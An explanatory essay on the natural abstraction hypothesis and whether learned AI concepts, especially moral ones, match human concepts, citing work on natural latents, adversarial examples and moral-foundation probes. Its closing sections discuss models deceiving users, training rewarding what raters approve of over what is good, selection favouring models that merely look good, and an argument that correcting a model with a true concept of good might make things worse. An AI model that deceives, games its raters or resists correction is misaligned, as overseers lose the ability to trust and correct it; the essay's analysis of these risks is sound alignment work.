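Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea a precise form. A latent is something a learner infers instead of observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are two parts of the world. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

independence: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

recoverability: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

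Independence means that once we know Λ, neither part gives us any more information about the other. Recoverability means that we can work out Λ from either part alone.

Suppose a farmer fills two crates with apples from the same tree, which bears either red or green apples. Some apples get bruised, and the number of bruises in one crate is independent of the number in the other. We can compare three ways to summarize the crates.

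| Summary | Are the crates independent, given the summary? | Can we recover it from either crate? |
|---|---|---|
| The crates contain apples | No, because red apples in one mean red apples in the other | Yes |
| The apples' variety | Yes | Yes |
| The variety and the number of bruises in crate 1 | Yes | No, because crate 2 does not reveal the bruises in crate 1 |

Only the variety is a natural latent. Suppose another learner, Bob, makes the same predictions about the crates but summarizes them in an unfamiliar way. We know only that the crates are independent given his summary. If one value of that summary were compatible with both red and green apples, independence would allow crate 1 to hold red apples while crate 2 held green ones. This never happens, so every value of Bob's summary must determine the variety. We can therefore translate Bob's concepts into ours, at least for the variety.

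Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob's summary might be the complete contents of crate 1 or the complete contents of crate 2. For our concept to be translatable in both cases, we must be able to recover it from either crate.

Their standard physical example is the temperature of a gas in a sealed container. Measuring any moderately large portion of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and portions far enough apart have almost nothing else in common.

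The theorem also holds approximately, which matters because few things in the world meet its conditions exactly. In another of their examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Unless the coin is almost fair, both batches will have the same majority, heads or tails. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bit of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bit of uncertainty about the majority.

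### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only to learners that make the same predictions about the same two parts of the world. If Bob's camera can't distinguish red apples from green ones, Bob makes different predictions, and the theorem does not apply. Color categories similarly depend on the eyes of the people who use them and on how they are used. Some parts of the world have no natural latent.

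Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that someone could work out the variety from Bob's summary. Bob might not represent the variety separately, and finding it could be difficult. Wentworth and Lorell expect, but do not prove, that many systems use natural latents, because these are the smallest summaries that explain how the parts are related.

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) examines learners whose predictions are only nearly the same. It models them as transducers, which are machines with hidden states that take actions as inputs and produce observations. A machine that outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on needs only two states. A four-state machine could produce the same output, but merging its states in pairs would give the two-state machine, so the two machines share a structure.

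Cifuentes proves that some simple patterns of behavior have implementations that share no such structure, even approximately. But for two restricted kinds of transducer, small differences in behavior lead to only small differences between the simplest machines that produce it. In one kind, the current state, action and observation fully determine the next state. Experiments have found some signs of this kind of structure in neural networks. The mathematical result supports the second step of the argument only if real networks belong to one of these two kinds.

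Human values would have difficulty meeting the two conditions. Suppose the two parts of the world are the moral judgments of two towns. For a concept of fairness to be a natural latent, we would have to be able to work it out from either town's judgments alone, so it could include only what the towns agree on. It would also have to account for everything their judgments have in common. But the towns may share a religion, a legal system and a history, and a summary that covered all of these would be much broader than fairness.

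### Whether capable learners need the same concepts

*Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the second step, arguing that when two systems share concepts, it is almost entirely because the systems are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form a concept of blue, however long it watches the same scene as one with a color camera. Someone who has never encountered a laptop has no concept of one, and a tarantula exposed to lectures on Bulgarian history would not form a concept of Bulgaria.

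The essay's most careful example is a game on a 6-by-6 grid of pixels, each black or white. The player moves a cursor and can change the color of the pixel under it. Suppose the player scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory could have a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels. A program that has to be short would do better to use two concepts, "top half" and "bottom half".

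Suppose a second short program scores points for white pixels around the edge and black pixels in the 4 by 4 square in the middle. It would need the concepts "edge" and "middle" instead. The two programs have the same world, senses and memory limits, but their different goals lead to different concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural* warns that if the hypothesis requires learners to have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it comes close to the claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

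A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that it does not require systems to have similar goals or limits. On this account, each environment has a definite set of natural concepts. A narrow system uses only some of them, but one that can pursue many different goals would need nearly all. The defender also argued that differences in senses matter less as systems become more capable. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but they formed concepts of both once they had the science to use them.

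This is a good answer to the pixel game, since a player that had to win under many scoring rules would benefit from both pairs of concepts. It also fits Akbarinia's finding that networks trained to recognize objects had human-like color categories, while those trained only to detect edges did not. But it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because if a capable system lacked some supposedly natural concept, a defender could always say that the system was not general enough. Avoiding this would require a definition of generality that does not refer to the concepts a system has.

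### Convergence as a fact about learners

Kulveit (2026), in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, accepts that learners often agree but draws a weaker conclusion. He compares shared concepts to convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar bodies because each had to move quickly through water, although their ancestors looked very different. But this shape also depends on having a spine, since squid and octopuses hunt in the same water without one and look nothing like sharks.

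In the same way, learners may form the same concept because their data, limits and tasks are similar. Their agreement can be real and useful but disappear when one of these changes. Kulveit accepts that natural latents are one source of agreement. But agreement between similar learners does not show that a concept is natural, because a merely convergent concept would produce the same agreement.

Learners that have more in common should then agree more. Kulveit would expect aliens to discover arithmetic, geometry and the idea of an object, because physics is the same everywhere. Aliens of roughly our size might also have concepts of liquids, containers and tools. Only those that studied people, or learned from human data, would be likely to have our concepts of money and promises.

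Language and image models belong to the last group. Almost all their data describe things on a human scale, and even satellite pictures and medical scans come from instruments that people designed and aimed. Agreement between these models is therefore poor evidence about what a learner without human data would find.

A commenter objected that Kulveit had not clearly explained how natural and convergent concepts differ, and suggested that the natural abstraction hypothesis should require learners to share only two nearly universal pressures, to predict well and to use little time and memory. The difference is then easier to test, because a concept is natural if it appears in every learner under those two pressures and only convergent if it also requires human eyes, human text or a certain architecture. By this standard, the order of hues around the color wheel is convergent, since it depends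 on our three kinds of cone cell.

### Agreement under optimization

Kulveit's main example is image classifiers, which mostly label ordinary photographs of apples and toasters as people would. But someone can search for tiny changes to a photograph of an apple that make a classifier label it a toaster with high confidence. A person looking at the changed photograph still sees an apple, with at most some faint noise.

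A simplified network shows how this can happen. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, which we can put on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that the network multiplies each number by either 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. It answers "toaster" if the total is above zero and "apple" if it is below. A certain photograph of an apple has a total of −1. If we now change every number by 0.01, always in the direction that raises the total, we add

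150,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1.5

The total is now 0.5, so the network outputs "toaster". Random changes of the same size would almost cancel out, typically moving the total by only about 0.004. So we could test the network on a huge number of slightly noisy photographs without finding the problem, but a deliberate search would find it at once.

Kulveit notes that pictures also stop looking like apples to people when the search is not hostile and only optimizes them to be as apple-like as possible for the network.

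Fort and colleagues, whose work Kulveit describes, reduced the problem by giving the network several copies of each picture at different resolutions and requiring consistent answers across them. Shrinking a picture averages neighboring pixels, which removes much of the fine noise, so a change has to be visible at larger scales too if it is to fool the network. The changes that still did so made sense to people. To turn a cloud into a mountain, the search added a dark outline and left the white areas as snow. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, it made the elephant green and added spikes.

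Kulveit concludes that learners trained on internet pictures converge on human-like concepts of mountains and elephants, but only if something in their design makes them treat different scales consistently. The experiment shows that agreement on ordinary pictures can hide a large difference, and that a change in design can reduce it. But it is also compatible with natural abstractions. An elephant is still an elephant whether we see it from nearby or far away, so requiring consistency across scales reflects a fact about the world. Perhaps ordinary classifiers had not yet found the natural concept.

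A machine's concept of human values can pass every ordinary test and still fail when the machine uses it as a goal. Suppose there are a million possible plans, 100 of them excellent. A machine judges 99.9% of the plans exactly as we would, but it also rates the other 1,000, which are all harmful, as excellent. If we checked its judgment on 100 random plans, we would have about a 90% chance of finding no mistakes. But if the machine carried out a random plan from the 1,100 it rates excellent, there would be about a 91% chance that the plan was harmful.

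### Whether goodness is a natural concept

Wentworth argues that human values could be natural even though they are largely a collection of habits and feelings that happened to help our ancestors survive and reproduce. Trees are also a messy product of evolution, yet "tree" is a useful summary. So is "human", and Wentworth expects people to have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. A good model of people should therefore include their values as one of its components. Wentworth's largest doubt about the 70% estimate was whether this reasoning works as well for a property of a thing as for the thing itself.

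Several people who commented on Kulveit's post doubted that different kinds of agents would come to share human values as concepts. One guessed that they will not reliably form the concept of "good" as people understand it, though agents that need to predict people might. Another argued that our moral instincts are adaptations for cooperating in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, so intelligent creatures that lived like ants might not have them.

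This matters less for value learning than it might seem, because we only need the machines we build and train ourselves to share our concept of harm, and we can give them as much human data as we like. Agreement that exists only because people and machines learned from the same culture is an artifact of shared training, but it could still be useful. For a concept that people invented, such as a promise, human data may be the only possible source.

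Human-like concepts should also make values easier to teach, because a learner extends each example to cases it represents as similar. Suppose we tell a machine not to read a friend's diary without permission. If it represents diaries as similar to private letters and medical records, it will probably not read those without permission either. If it represents them as similar to other handwritten books, it might refuse to open a handwritten cookbook but read the medical records.

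However, common data produce agreement only about the kinds of cases the data cover. People have written a great deal about lying to a friend, but very little about situations that only advanced AI could create. We could expect a machine to extend a natural concept to new cases much as we would, but we have less reason to expect this if the concept is merely convergent, and we can test only the familiar cases.

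Kulveit applies the distinction to Claude Opus 3, a model Anthropic released in 2024. Some people think its training gave it a fairly general, possibly natural, concept of good. If they are right, it would be safer to hand decisions over to such systems, and people who insisted on correcting them might even make things worse. If the concept is only convergent, the model may be genuinely good today, but strong optimization could lead it into cases where its idea of goodness differs from ours. That would be a reason to worry about heavy reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, and about building more powerful systems on the model's judgment. Kulveit does not know which view is right and planned to discuss moral concepts in a later post.

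In *Dialogue*, a conversation published in 2026, two writers on AI risk disagree about whether language models have grasped a natural concept of good. The writer known as davidad thinks models grasped one sometime between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. On this view, the most efficient way to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and make them more coherent. Gabriel Alfour believes that neither people nor models have discovered such a concept, and that human morality works reasonably well close to everyday experience but fails badly outside it.

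Davidad's evidence comes mainly from long conversations with models. Davidad thinks that people with more than 1,000 hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours, and that question-and-answer tests do not capture the concept at all. Alfour objects that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt, and that their output tends to reflect the user.

Alfour's objection is strong. If a model adapts to its user, a user who believes in a natural concept of good will tend to find signs of it, whether or not it exists. Alfour also proposes a more useful standard, by which someone who had found the concept should be able to give better answers to hard questions, such as how to write a constitution or what to do with unlimited power. When the two tried questions about abortion and the genetic selection of embryos, they soon disagreed about which considerations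 mattered. Their disagreement gives no sign that either has a reliable way to find the right answers, though it doesn't show that there are none.

### Moral concepts inside language models

Recent experiments have looked for moral concepts in the models' representations. Several use Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and pairs each with its opposite, such as care with harm and loyalty with betrayal. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these foundations correspond to clearly separable directions inside language models. The models learned to separate them during their initial training on text, and the separation matches how people label moral language.

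In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six simple classifiers, called probes, one for each moral foundation, on the representations of several open models. The directions the probes found were related but did not merge into a single detector for everything moral. Their arrangement was consistent across architectures and model sizes, and it appeared early in training, well before the probes reached their full accuracy.

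Reblitz-Richardson concludes that this arrangement reflects the statistics of the text, although it looks like good evidence for a universal structure. Moral Foundations Theory predicts that concerns about individuals, such as care and fairness, form one group, and concerns that hold communities together, such as loyalty and authority, form another. The study found no sign of this division, but its test could not have produced a significant result. Six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the predicted division would fit best by chance one time in ten, which is above the usual limit of one in twenty.

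The consistency across architectures makes it less likely that one particular design produced the arrangement. But all the models learned from human text, much of it probably the same, so comparing them cannot show whether the arrangement reflects the structure of morality or the habits of people who write about it. Another weakness is that a probe could separate many examples of betrayal from examples of cruelty by vocabulary alone, since the two usually involve different words.

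Reblitz-Richardson also studied dilemmas, in which two foundations conflict. The direction for a dilemma was partly a combination of the directions for its two foundations, and this relationship was 2.7 times as strong as for mismatched pairs. But most of the dilemma direction's variation was specific to the conflict. Reblitz-Richardson takes this to mean that the models represent the tension between two values, not a decision about which should take priority. Two models could therefore have very similar concepts of loyalty and fairness and still choose differently between them.

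Moral judgments vary even within a single model. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) presented moral dilemmas in several languages and found that the effect of a scenario's wording on models' decisions depended on the language. Emphasizing care had a similar effect in culturally distant languages, which suggests that the models do not just reproduce the values of each language's speakers. Native speakers' values predicted the models' decisions only occasionally and inconsistently.

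These findings are compatible, because representing a moral concern is different from deciding how much weight to give it. Care might have a similar effect across languages because people everywhere share that concern, or because a single model processed all the languages, a problem that also affected Loyola and colleagues' comparison of color words. Using a separate model for each language would be a better test, particularly if researchers asked the models about situations that none of their training texts discuss.

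People also disagree about values, which raises the question of whose concepts a machine should match. Emotion words vary more across language families than color words do, and moral words may vary as well. If they do, a machine could match one community's concept of harm much more closely than another's.

### Understanding values without acting on them

A machine can have a human concept without caring about what the concept describes. Biologists understand the dance that honeybees use to direct each other to flowers, without wanting to collect nectar themselves. *Abstractions are not Natural* notes that understanding the dance took them years of study because they had no use for the concept in daily life. Similarly, a successful con artist needs an excellent understanding of trust. A machine that understood our values perfectly could use that knowledge to help us or deceive us, or might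 not use it at all.

Davidad accepts the distinction in *Dialogue*, agreeing that models still often try to deceive their users and saying that the models have grasped the concept of good but don't reliably act on it. Davidad compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation but makes mistakes in an exam. This comparison assumes that the models are trying to apply the concept and failing, but their deception could also mean that they are pursuing something else.

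This is the problem in the fourth step of the hopeful argument. Wentworth points out that a perfect simulation of a person would contain all the information about that person's values, but nobody could use it as a goal without knowing which part represents those values. A simple representation would be easier to specify as a goal, but training would still have to select it rather than a similar one.

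Training data about what people want are always only a proxy for it. Suppose people rate 1,000 of a model's answers, and in 50 cases they approve of a harmful answer because it sounds confident. The concept "what is good for people" then predicts 950 of the ratings correctly, while "what the raters approve of" predicts all 1,000. Training that rewards accuracy will favor the second concept, even if the model already represents the first perfectly.

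If the 50 mistakes were random, the model could not predict them, and the concept of what is good would do as well as any other. Wentworth's hope similarly depends on data that are good enough for the model to benefit from using its concept of human values, but noisy enough that it can't gain more by learning how people produced the data. Wentworth concedes that this middle range may not exist, and thinks that most of the objectives developers use would fail.

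Developers can try many objectives and keep the models that seem to behave well, but this selects for models that look good to developers. Wentworth thinks the resulting deception, which need not be intentional, is the most likely way for the plan to fail.

An alternative is to search inside the trained network for its representation of human values and use that directly as the goal. Probes that find directions for care and fairness are a small step toward this. But Wentworth notes that nobody knows what kind of thing to look for, so researchers might not recognize the right representation if they found it. A direction that separates descriptions of kindness and cruelty is also far from a goal that would remain safe under strong optimization. If the plan worked, Wentworth expects the resulting AI could help design safer successors, but its developers would have no sure way to tell whether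 it had worked.
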